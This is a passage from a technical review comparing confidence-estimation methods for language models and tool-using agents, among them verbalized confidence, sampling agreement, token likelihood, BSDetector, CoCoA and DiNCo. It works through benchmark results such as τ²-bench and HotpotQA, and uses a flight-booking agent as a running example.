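Five samples detect errors better than one stated percentage for the first three models, but worse for GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more between samples, which would weaken methods based on similarity. SelfCheckGPT, a different agreement score, tests whether the samples contradict the answer given. It does better for GPT-5-mini, at 0.75, but still worse than the single stated percentage.

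In the first two columns, agreement also uses five times as many samples as stated confidence. With equal sampling, stated confidence does better. Wang and Zhang averaged the stated confidence within each group of answers with the same meaning and chose the group with the highest average. This method reached a mean AUROC of 0.81 over the free-form sets, while the best of the 11 purely sampling-based scores reached 0.78. The averaged score uses both the samples and their stated confidence, so it is not purely verbal.

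Changing the prompt wording makes a similar difference. Wang and Zhang also asked models for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, including a "none of the above" option. Confidence from a single reply to that prompt scored 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the plain request and 0.76 for semantic entropy. A developer who finds that stated confidence performs badly therefore has reason to try another prompt before turning to repeated sampling.

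### Multiple-choice questions

On TruthfulQA, verbalized confidence from one reply beats semantic entropy by 0.07. The questions target common misconceptions, which may lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer across samples. Tan and colleagues found that agreement between samples misses such errors. Wang and Zhang's results include only one multiple-choice set, so we cannot use them to separate the effect of the format from that of the subject.

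*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on multiple-choice questions that were not chosen to target misconceptions. The questions covered graduate-level science, professional knowledge and mixed reasoning. Verbalized confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.745, against 0.741 for semantic entropy with ten samples. Agreement was no longer clearly worse, but it had no advantage and took roughly ten times the computation. The question format may not be the only cause, because reasoning models may also be better at stating confidence than the older models behind the original claim.

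### BSDetector and a weighted sum

The simplest way to combine signals is to add them with fixed weights. BSDetector, published in 2024, does this with an agreement score $a$ and a verdict $r$ that the model gives when asked whether its own answer is correct. "Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0:

$$C = 0.7\,a + 0.3\,r$$

In the booking example, 7 of 10 samples predict a refund. If the agent judges that prediction correct, the score is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.79$. The score is 0.64 if the verdict is "not sure" and 0.49 if it is "incorrect".

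These weights limit how much self-assessment can lower the score of a false belief that the samples share. Suppose all ten samples predict a refund but the agent, when asked, judges the prediction incorrect. That prediction scores 0.70. It still ranks above a prediction that only half the samples support but the agent judges correct, which scores 0.65. Self-assessment can change the score by at most 0.3, the same as a change of about 0.43 in agreement.

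In Wang and Zhang's tests, BSDetector reached a mean AUROC of 0.776 on the free-form questions, compared with 0.72 for a single plain confidence request and 0.783 for SelfCheckGPT, which uses agreement alone. Combining agreement with a second signal using fixed weights, as BSDetector does, did not guarantee an improvement.

### CoCoA and a product of uncertainties

CoCoA (short for Confidence–Consistency Aggregation) works with uncertainty and multiplies its two parts. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' version, the first part is the negative logarithm of the answer's sequence probability. The second is the average dissimilarity between the answer $\hat{o}$ and $m$ sampled alternatives $o_j$:

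$$U = \big(-\ln P(\hat{o}\mid x)\big)\times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-s(\hat{o},o_j)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1 from an entailment model. For "refund issued", the sequence probability is 0.71, so the first part is 0.34. If the seven matching samples have similarity 1 and the other three have similarity 0, the second part is 0.3 and the product is 0.10.

The formula multiplies its two parts, so the result is high only when both are high. If all the samples match the prediction, the product is 0 however improbable the wording was. This helps when a correct answer has an unusual wording, but it also means CoCoA cannot detect a wrong prediction that every sample repeats. Length also affects the score. The longer wording "refund issued to the original card" had a sequence probability of 0.46, which raises the product to 0.23 if the samples are as similar to it as to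 the shorter wording.

Hobelsberger and colleagues mention a more cautious rule for high-risk uses, which takes the larger of the two uncertainties. It would flag a prediction when either uncertainty was high, so it would accept fewer predictions. The two uncertainties have different scales, so a designer would need to make them comparable first.

CoCoA did slightly better than sequence probability on BoolQ and SQuAD and tied with it on TriviaQA. On GSM8K it did worse (0.786 against 0.838) but was better calibrated (ECE of 0.081 against 0.104).

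Hobelsberger and colleagues turned the product into a confidence between 0 and 1 by capping extreme values at the 98th percentile of the evaluation set, rescaling the rest and reversing the direction. Accepting only answers with confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy from 61% to 87% on TriviaQA, with 53% of answers accepted, and from 68% to 89% on GSM8K, with 39% accepted. However, the rescaling used the whole set of answers being tested. An agent that scores one prediction at a time would have to take the limits from earlier cases, and the share of answers above 0.8 would then change if the new cases were harder.

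### DiNCo and confidence in rival answers

A model can state high confidence in two answers that cannot both be right. DiNCo (Distractor-Normalized Coherence) uses this inconsistency to reduce overconfidence. It first obtains a confidence $c$ for the chosen answer $\hat{o}$ and for several rivals $o'$, then computes

$$\beta=\max\Big(1,\;c(\hat{o})+\sum_{o'} c(o')\,w_u(o')\,w_c(o')\Big)$$

The weight $w_u$ stops two wordings of the same rival from counting twice, and $w_c$ reduces the influence of rivals that do not contradict the chosen answer. An entailment model supplies both weights. The final score averages the normalized confidence with agreement:

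$$C=\tfrac{1}{2}\,a+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{c(\hat{o})}{\beta}$$

Suppose the booking agent states 0.95 for "refund issued", 0.60 for "fare not refundable" and 0.45 for "travel credit issued", and that both weights are 1 for each rival. Then $\beta$ is 2.0 and the normalized confidence is 0.475. Averaging that with agreement of 0.7 gives a final score of 0.59. If the agent had stated 0.05 and 0 for the rivals, $\beta$ would have been 1 and the final score 0.83. The method therefore gives different scores to two cases with the same stated confidence.

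Normalization helps only if the model assigns meaningful confidence to competing outcomes. An agent that is highly confident in an outdated refund rule may state low confidence in every outcome except a refund, which would leave its original 0.95 unchanged.

Wang and Zhang tested a simplified DiNCo that asked for five candidate answers in one reply. Its mean AUROC on free-form questions was 0.817, compared with 0.776 for BSDetector. Averaging the stated probabilities of candidate answers over five samples, without DiNCo's normalization formula, did about as well (0.825), so much of DiNCo's advantage may come from making the model compare alternatives.

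SteerConf had the highest mean on those questions, 0.826. It asks for confidence under prompts ranging from very cautious to very confident, then multiplies the average stated confidence by a measure of how stable the numbers are and by the share of prompts that give the most common answer. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.765, below the 0.800 from one reply that listed two candidate answers with their probabilities. SteerConf's calibration error on TruthfulQA was 0.02 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.25 for GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang think GPT-5-mini reacts too strongly to the most cautious prompt, which would mean that one of the formula's inputs isn't comparable across models.

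Pandey and colleagues combine a model's stated confidence with a hedging ratio taken from a single reasoning text. To get the ratio, they count hedging phrases, such as "maybe", relative to phrases that show checking, such as "let me verify". They then standardize both scores and add them. The combined score had a mean AUROC of 0.790 on their multiple-choice questions and beat stated confidence in 16 of 21 model and question-set pairings. But for Qwen3 4B, whose stated confidence was weak, the hedging ratio alone did better than the combined score.

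### A lower Brier score with a higher calibration error

A combined score can improve on one measure and get worse on another. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-20b to grade students' short science answers as correct or incorrect. They used 10% of their 4,562 human-graded answers to fit the confidence scores and tested on the rest.

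Cong and colleagues computed their combined score with a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. Its inputs were verbalized confidence, token likelihood, agreement, the length of the student's answer and a measure of ambiguity. For the ambiguity measure, they grouped similar answers from the 10% sample, calculated how mixed the human grades were in each group, and gave each new answer the value of its nearest group. They applied the same calibration procedure to the combined score and to each single signal.

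| Score | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Largest calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| Token likelihood | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
| Agreement | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
| Combined, without ambiguity | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Combined, with ambiguity | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

The best combined score cut the Brier score from agreement's 0.186 to 0.138, while ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.044. Both can happen because the Brier score also rewards separation. If all scores within a bin are equal, it splits into two terms:

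$$\mathrm{BS}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b)^2+\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)$$

The first term measures miscalibration. The second is small when each bin contains almost only correct cases or almost only incorrect ones.

For example, suppose half of 100 predictions are right. Scoring every prediction 0.5 gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. A second score is 0.8 for 50 predictions, of which 90% are right, and 0.2 for the other 50, of which 10% are right. Its ECE is 0.10 because each group is off by 10 percentage points, but its Brier score is only 0.10. The second score is less well calibrated but much better at finding errors.

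The grading results allow a rough estimate of how much each term changed. The miscalibration term is at most the ECE times the largest gap, which is 0.008 for agreement, and at least the square of the ECE, which is 0.002 for the best combined score. Better calibration can therefore explain at most about 0.006 of the 0.048 fall in the Brier score. Nearly all of the improvement came from separating correct and incorrect answers better, though these figures are approximate because scores vary within a bin.

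The three signals and answer length account for only part of that improvement. Without the ambiguity measure, the combined score was 0.172, which is 0.014 lower than agreement alone. Adding the ambiguity measure, which depends on human grades for similar answers, lowered the score by another 0.034. A comparable input for the booking agent would be a record of whether past cancellations on similar fares produced refunds.

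The forest also estimates whether the student's answer is correct, not whether the language model graded it correctly. It can rate an answer as probably incorrect when the model graded it as correct, so part of its advantage may come from being a better grader. The equivalent for the booking agent would be a second predictor of refunds, trained on real outcomes, and not just a better measure of how far to trust the first prediction.

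### Training agreement into stated confidence

If repeated sampling is informative, a model could be trained to give the same information in a single reply, which would take less compute. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions, with the method and success criteria registered in advance. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of test questions. Its verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its first-token probabilities.

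Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and set a target confidence for each question, from 5% if none of the ten was correct to 95% if all were. The registered plan used only questions where the most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets, so the model had almost no examples of when to state low confidence. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the experiment failed by the criteria set in advance.

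In a second run outside the registered plan, Cacioli kept all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.501, so the result did not come simply from learning a different format. The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, each on about half the questions. It was right on 22% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77% of those where it stated 95%. A confidence gate could accept the 95% group but could not apply a stricter threshold within it. Accuracy also remained low, at 49.7%.

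Cacioli compares these results with an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples. Cacioli explains this figure by the number of correct samples, which can't be counted without the answer key, so it does not measure agreement as a deployed system could compute it. If all ten samples gave the same wrong answer, that answer would rank lowest by the number of correct samples but highest by agreement. By comparison, Hobelsberger and colleagues' agreement score reached 0.793 on the same trivia set with a different small model.

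The training targets also depend on the answer key. Cacioli describes them as coming from the model's own samples and not from an external source of correct answers, but computing them requires counting the correct samples. The second run therefore shows that labelled examples can teach a small model to state more useful confidence, but it does not test whether agreement without labels could do so. Someone training an outcome predictor this way would need to label the samples by running the actions or finding records of earlier runs.

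### Tools, state and consequences

In these studies, the model receives all its evidence with the question. An agent can gather more during the task, for example by looking up the fare rule before it predicts a refund, so its confidence should change as it works. SQuAD and CoQA are closest to this situation, because the model reads supplied text much as an agent reads a tool's reply. In Wang and Zhang's tests, mean AUROC on CoQA was 0.67 for a single stated percentage and 0.73 for semantic entropy, and both methods scored higher on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Wang and Zhang suggest that long conversations add uncertainty that comparing answers does not fully capture, and they list agents and tool use as settings that still need testing.

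Unlike the answer to a trivia question, the correct outcome prediction for a tool call can also change because of an earlier call. "Refund issued" may be right the first time an agent cancels a booking and wrong if it sends the identical request again. Ten samples can reflect that change only if the prompt includes a record of the agent's earlier actions and the model takes it into account.

An agent may act on a wrong prediction, whereas a model's wrong answer to a trivia question has no further consequences. For example, an agent that wrongly predicts a refund might book a replacement flight that the customer cannot afford without it. AUROC gives this error the same weight as a harmless mistake about the wording of a confirmation message.

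## Evidence from completed tool-use tasks

On completed tool-use tasks, agreement between repeated runs separates successes from failures slightly better on average than self-assessment, and both do better than token likelihood. But the ranking changes with the model and the task, and counting the agent's turns works about as well. Most of these scores can only be computed after the run ends, so an agent could not have used them to decide whether to take an action.

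### Five models and four sets of tasks

The main evidence is a comparison that Bouchard and Chauhan published in August 2026. They used 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4 (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) and 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench (50 airline, 114 telecom and 114 retail), in which another language model played the customer. Each of five agents attempted every task once at temperature 0 and three more times at 0.7. Bouchard and Chauhan then tested how well each confidence score predicted whether the temperature-0 attempt, called the reference run, had succeeded.

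The benchmarks measure success mainly by results. For airline tasks, τ²-bench compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced, and checks that the agent told the customer any required facts. An agent could therefore pass even if it wrongly predicted a refund, so the study provides only indirect evidence about outcome predictions.

None of the five models was among the strongest of late 2026. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, succeeded on 49% of the BFCL-v4 tasks and 55–74% of the tasks in each τ²-bench set. Across the 20 combinations of model and task set, success rates ranged from 5% to 80%.

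### Combining token probabilities over a run

An agent's run contains many separate pieces of text, so a token-likelihood score needs a rule for combining them. Bouchard and Chauhan first computed a confidence $s_i$ for the action at each turn $i$, which is either a tool call or a message to the customer. They then combined the $T$ values in several ways, including the mean, the minimum, the first turn alone and the last turn alone:

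$$g_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}s_i,\qquad g_{\min}=\min_i s_i,\qquad g_{\text{first}}=s_1,\qquad g_{\text{last}}=s_T$$

Suppose the booking agent's three turns score 0.95, 0.60 and 0.98, and the agent cancelled the wrong booking in the second turn. The minimum score, 0.60, reflects the agent's doubt in that turn most clearly. The mean, 0.84, reflects it less clearly, and the first and last scores don't reflect it at all. A weakness of the minimum is that a longer run has more chances to contain a low score even if nothing goes wrong.

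The rule for reducing per-turn scores to one score per run affected the results more than any other part of the token-likelihood scores. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn. For GPT-4o mini, the minimum of the length-normalized scores had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. Withholding the telecom runs with the lowest scores would have left a lower success rate among the remaining runs than withholding runs at random.

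The main results contain 240 AUROCs for token likelihood, from 12 scorers on the 20 combinations. Of these, 91 were below 0.5. About 120 would be if token likelihood carried no information, so the scores are better than noise overall, but not by much. In 21 cases, the whole 95% interval was below 0.5, meaning higher token confidence went with failure. Most of these cases were telecom tasks. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that a failing agent often repeats itself, and repeated text is easy to predict.

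More elaborate rules did not fix the problem. Bouchard and Chauhan adapted ideas from SAUP, a method that weights each step's uncertainty according to the agent's situation. One version gave more weight to steps where the conversation had drifted from the original task. These rules averaged at most 0.43 on the τ²-bench tasks, compared with 0.53 for the best simple rule. They did not fully reproduce SAUP, which needs labels that the benchmark does not supply.

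### Measuring agreement between runs

The simplest way to measure agreement is to compare the agent's final message with those from the three resampled runs. Bouchard and Chauhan did this with an entailment model that estimated how likely the messages were to contradict each other. This comparison can miss differences in what the agent did, because it uses only the agent's own account. For example, two runs can both end with "your booking is cancelled" when only one of them cancelled it.

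They therefore also compared the actions. Let $S$ be the set of action types in the reference run and $S_j$ the set in resampled run $j$. Action-set agreement is the average share of action types that the two runs have in common:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|S\cap S_j|}{|S\cup S_j|}$$

Another score takes the order of actions into account. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one run's sequence of action types $\sigma$ into the other's, and divides by the length of the longer run:

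$$1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\mathrm{ED}(\sigma,\sigma_j)}{\max(T,T_j)}$$

Suppose the reference run looks up the booking, cancels it and then messages the customer, while a resampled run sends the message first. Both runs contain the same three actions, so action-set agreement is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, so order agreement is only 1/3. Two other scores compare the first action and the frequency of each action type. All four scores ignore tool-call arguments, so cancelling booking A counts as the same action as cancelling booking B.

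The last kind of agreement relies on a judge, a small Gemini model that received two complete transcripts, including the tool-call arguments, and classified whether they led to the same outcome for the customer. It could count different routes as equivalent. Bouchard and Chauhan checked 1,365 of its verdicts against the airline and retail databases. When the judge labeled two runs equivalent, it was right 88% of the time, and it identified 93% of the equivalent pairs. The check left out pairs in which both runs failed, because the database test could not show whether they had failed in the same way.

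The study used P(True) and verbalized confidence for self-assessment. The model read the transcript of its own run up to the last action, along with the company's policy and the tool descriptions, and judged whether it had completed the task.

### Average results

The table gives the results by family. Bouchard and Chauhan took the value from the best scorer in each family for each combination of model and task set, then averaged these values.

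| Family | Scorers to choose from | Mean of best AUROCs | Highest AUROC | Extra computation per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | 4 | 0.705 | 0.849 | 3 runs |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0.691 | 0.885 | 1 model call |
| Judged agreement | 1 | 0.686 | 0.868 | 3 runs, 3 judge calls |
| Token likelihood | 12 | 0.628 | 0.725 | none |
| Message agreement | 1 | 0.603 | 0.832 | 3 runs, 6 entailment checks |

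Taking the best scorer favours families with more scorers, because some will look good by luck. A typical 95% interval extended 0.10 either side of the AUROC, so the standard error was about 0.05. If errors of that size were independent, the best of four equally good scorers would look about 0.05 better than it was, and the best of two about 0.03 better. Scorers in the same family share data, so the real effect is probably smaller, but action agreement leads self-assessment by only 0.014.

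For a fairer comparison, the next table uses one scorer throughout. It shows averages of the published AUROCs for the 15 combinations that involve τ²-bench. It also includes a simple baseline from the same study, which ranks runs as more likely to have succeeded the fewer turns the agent took.

| Score | Mean AUROC on τ²-bench |
|---|---|
| Judged agreement | 0.68 |
| Number of turns | 0.66 |
| Action-set agreement | 0.64 |
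| P(True) | 0.59 |
| Sequence probability, last turn | 0.53 |

Judged agreement now has a clearer lead over self-assessment, but it barely beats turn count. For MiniMax-M3 on airline tasks, turn count scored 0.78, higher than any agreement or self-assessment score for that model. Bouchard and Chauhan did not test whether agreement adds information beyond turn count. Some of agreement's apparent value may arise because hard tasks produce both longer and more varied runs.

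### Where the order reverses

Self-assessment did best on BFCL-v4, where P(True) had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models and averaged 0.79, compared with 0.72 for action-set agreement. It may have done worse on τ²-bench because success there depends partly on instructions given to the simulated customer, which the model does not see when it assesses its run.

On airline tasks, agreement had the highest AUROC of any family for four of the five models. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where a token-likelihood score was ahead by less than 0.01. Agreement beat self-assessment for all five, but mostly by less than the uncertainty in the difference:

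| Model | Best self-assessment | Best agreement | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 (−0.14 to 0.34) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.12 (−0.06 to 0.29) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.18 (−0.04 to 0.40) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.61) |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.08 (−0.18 to 0.36) |

Only the result for Qwen3.5-9B is clear. On the 50 airline tasks, four of the models had between 10 and 13 runs in their smaller group (either successes or failures, whichever was fewer). In task sets where the smaller group had fewer than 20 runs, the typical interval widened to ±0.17.

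Judged agreement failed badly for GPT-4o mini on telecom tasks, with an AUROC of 0.342. The model succeeded on only 11% of them, and a rough calculation shows why that matters. Over all τ²-bench tasks, the judge called two successful runs equivalent 95% of the time, a success and a failure 22% of the time, and two failures 40% of the time. If every run succeeds with probability $q$, the expected agreement is

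$$0.95q+0.22(1-q)\ \text{ for a successful reference run,}\qquad 0.22q+0.40(1-q)\ \text{ for a failed one.}$$

Successful and failed runs have the same expected agreement when $q$ is about 0.20. At a success rate of 11%, expected agreement is 0.30 for a successful run and 0.38 for a failed one, so agreement wrongly ranks failed runs above successful ones. Most resampled runs disagree with a success because successes are rare at that rate. P(True), which does not depend on the other runs, reached 0.85 for the same model on the same tasks.

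The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. But easier tasks produce both more successes and more agreement, which can restore the right order. Qwen2.5-7B also succeeded on 11% of telecom tasks, and its action-set agreement scored 0.72. On airline tasks, its score fell to 0.22. The model failed 31 of the 50 airline tasks on all four attempts, and its attempts often agreed because they repeated the same unsuccessful plan.

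Calibration varied just as much, with expected calibration error ranging from 0.05 to 0.56 for verbalized confidence and P(True). A confidence gate that used these scores directly as probabilities would work well for some models and tasks and fail for others.

### GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5

Oh and colleagues tested two stronger models on τ²-bench. They averaged the negative log-likelihood of the agent's tokens over the whole run, and also averaged the confidence the agent stated at each turn.

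| Model and task set | Success rate | AUROC, token likelihood | AUROC, verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.580 |

Neither signal was consistently better, and the correlation with success was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. The last row provides little evidence about either signal because it includes only four failures (a 96.5% success rate on 114 tasks). Averaging confidence over turns may also have weakened the confidence signal, since low confidence at the one turn where the agent went wrong has little effect on the average. Bouchard and Chauhan instead asked for a single judgment of the whole transcript.

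Oh and colleagues left agreement out of this comparison, arguing that repeating long runs costs too much. They did test whether one could use an agent's token probabilities to predict what others will say. They compared the likelihood that the agent's model gave to the customer's messages with the likelihood from the model that played the customer, and the two distributions differed markedly. For outcome prediction, this suggests that an agent's token probabilities for a reply may be a poor guide to how likely that reply is, although the test covered only customers' messages and not the results of tool calls.

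### Repeating a run with search tools

Bouchard and Chauhan had only three resampled runs per task, and their agreement scores were still improving with each added run. On τ²-bench, judged agreement rose from an average of 0.63 with one extra run to 0.68 with three. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, for 8,000 runs in total.

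The ten runs contained 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences on average, depending on the model. Models were right 82–87% of the time when they followed at most two sequences, but only 41–65% of the time when they followed four or more. As an error signal, agreement had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78, which overlaps with the results for tool use even with many more runs. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed gave 87–88% accuracy on 54–62% of questions, an improvement of 6 to 14 percentage points over a single run.

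An agent can safely repeat a search ten times because searching changes nothing in the outside world, but cancelling a booking does. To measure agreement over complete runs, the agent would need a copy of the airline's system in which it could cancel the booking several times before touching the real one. With such a copy, the agent could also check directly whether the airline issued a refund.

### Scores available before an action

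Resampling only the next action, without executing it, takes less compute. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o mini on the 50 airline tasks. At each of 647 decision points, they kept the conversation fixed, sampled five possible next actions and counted how many matched the action the agent had taken. They scored each run by its average or minimum agreement. The highest AUROC for predicting whether a run succeeded was 0.588.

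They suggest that complete runs give a stronger signal because they include later events, such as whether the agent recovers from a mistake. But the evidence for a difference is weak. The best agreement score over complete runs was only 0.647 for the same model and tasks, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.81. The next-action test also compared only the type or name of each action. Agreement on names averaged 0.92, which left little variation, and a score that compared the arguments might have found more. Tests of individual calls before they run give better evidence on this than a test that predicts the outcome of a whole task.

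Even this test averaged over a finished run. Lin and colleagues instead measured the information a monitor would have while the agent was still working. At every step, they asked the agent how likely it was to complete the task. They compared these forecasts with a baseline fitted to other runs from the same experiment, which used only the number of steps taken so far.

The comparison used Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions. It also used two smaller models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where runs had a limit of 50 steps.

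| Task and model | AUROC, stated forecast | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The step number predicts outcomes well on ALFWorld because successful agents usually finish early, while failing ones continue towards the limit. An agent still running at step 40 will probably fail, regardless of its stated confidence. Llama's stated forecasts tended to be higher in runs that failed, so they did worse than chance. On HotpotQA, most runs took exactly three steps, so the step number was of little use for predicting outcomes. Stated confidence had a small lead there, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

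Multiplying the agent's confidence in each step gave an AUROC of 0.732 for Qwen on ALFWorld, about the same as using the step number as the predictor. This may not show that the agent has much insight, because a product of numbers below 1 falls with every step and so depends partly on how many steps the agent has taken.

Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model from earlier in 2026. Its forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, and this time the difference remained significant after the correction. But in this one comparison, the stronger model's forecasts were less well calibrated. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, yet its calibration error was about twice as high (0.248 versus 0.125).

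Forecasts also shifted toward overconfidence as runs went on. On ALFWorld, Qwen's average forecast was 12 percentage points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. The same shift occurred on HotpotQA, where fitting a single correction to all forecasts reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. An agent that asked for help only when its forecast fell below a threshold would therefore tend to ask too rarely late in a run, when it was most likely to be failing.

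When Lin and colleagues gave their HotpotQA baseline the final length of each run as well as the current step, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645. The final length isn't available to a monitor during a run, and it partly indicates the result, since runs that reached the step limit usually failed. Turn count, which did well in Bouchard and Chauhan's study, has the same advantage, as does any score computed from a complete transcript.

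### What trajectory metrics miss

Most of these comparisons rely on AUROC, which reflects only ranking. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, show how much this can hide when an agent gives a forecast at every step. They score the whole sequence of forecasts. With $F_t$ for the stated probability of eventual success at step $t$, $y$ equal to 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, and positive weights $w_t$ that add up to 1, one version of their score is

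$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\big[y\ln F_t+(1-y)\ln(1-F_t)\big]$$

A higher score is better, and the expected score is highest only if the agent reports the true probability at every step. Scores that first reduce the run to one number don't have this property. For example, an agent whose forecast falls from 0.9 to 0.1 after a failed call and an agent that forecasts 0.5 twice both average 0.5. A Brier score computed from the average can't distinguish them, although only the first agent responded to the failure.

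Raghu and colleagues applied the score to Gemma 4 31B on 201 τ²-bench runs. Nearly all of the model's stated confidences were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, and the researchers fitted a curve to convert them into more realistic probabilities. This changed AUROC by only 0.01 but improved the score by 5.67. The original forecasts scored far worse than a constant forecast equal to the average success rate, and the corrected ones beat it by just 0.008, so the correction fixed the scale of the numbers without making them much more informative.

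The size of the improvement needs some caution because much of it probably comes from the most extreme forecasts. A logarithmic score penalizes a forecast near 1.00 very heavily when the task fails. The direction of the result still matters for a confidence gate, since with Gemma's raw forecasts the booking agent would reach its 0.9 threshold for most predictions and skip many look-ups it needed.

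Unfinished runs cause a separate problem, because researchers can't include a run with no recorded result when they compute AUROC or calibration error. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 of 500 runs because the agent's output was unreadable. Of the remaining 308, 145 had reached the step limit without a result. These runs were three times as long as the completed ones and had almost the same average confidence. Leaving them out removes nearly half of the 308 cases, and probably the hardest ones. Counting them as failures, as τ²-bench does, keeps them in the evaluation but assumes that none would have succeeded with more time.

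### Detecting errors and fixing them

An agent can be very good at detecting its errors and still be unable to correct them. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) gives an example with Qwen2.5-3B on 30 tasks in a small household simulation. Before each action, the agent answered three reworded versions of the same prompt. If fewer than half of the answers matched its original choice, it replaced that choice with a new sample.

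Average agreement over a run separated successes from failures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990. But the method's replacements didn't change which 11 tasks the agent succeeded on, and the agent made 27 model calls per run with the method instead of 6 without it.

Sethi expresses the benefit of acting on a flag as a simple formula. Let $e$ be the share of flagged choices that are wrong, $r$ the chance that a replacement fixes a wrong choice, and $h$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The average gain in accuracy for each flagged choice is

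$$er-(1-e)h$$

AUROC does not measure $r$ or $h$. Suppose the booking agent flags 100 refund predictions, of which 30 are wrong because the model relies on an outdated fare rule. If new samples use the same rule, resampling fixes none of them and $r$ is 0. Looking up the current rule could fix nearly all 30 without making any of the other 70 wrong. A confidence score can therefore be useful for deciding when to look something up even if it is useless for deciding when to resample. Mehta's runs fit this pattern. According to Sethi, majority voting added at most 2 percentage points in those runs, far less than accepting only the answers on which runs agreed.

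In Sethi's larger test with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model made too few errors on the maths problems for even a perfect method to show a statistically significant benefit. It got only 4 of 60 wrong, so a method that replaced only wrong answers could change at most four results. A standard paired test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 5% level ($2\times0.5^6=0.03$, against $2\times0.5^4=0.125$ for four). The three methods that used agreement to decide when to replace an answer never did so on these problems. On household tasks, they replaced 1.3–4.3% of actions and turned three failures into successes, but simple voting also succeeded on those three tasks.

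This limit becomes more serious as agents improve, because stronger agents fail less often. At Kimi-K2.5's success rate on telecom tasks, an experiment would need about 170 tasks to contain six failures, and many more to measure how well a method corrects them.

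## Evidence from single steps and tool calls scored before they run

Studies that score each action separately get many more labelled cases than studies of whole tasks, and they can score an action in time to stop it if it is bad. Sampling mostly does poorly in these studies. In one comparison of seven models, agreement among samples detected wrong tool calls little better than chance. On web, phone and command-line steps, verbalized confidence usually ranked actions better than a score based on five samples, although neither did well.

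### Wrong tool calls that repeat

Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, tested detectors of hallucinated tool calls on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A hallucinated call is valid in form but wrong in content, such as one that cancels booking B when the customer asked about booking A. Token log-probabilities and agreement over five samples had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, and sampling took five times as much computation. Agreement can therefore be nearly useless for errors that an agent most needs to catch before a call runs, though these figures don't include a comparison with verbalized confidence.

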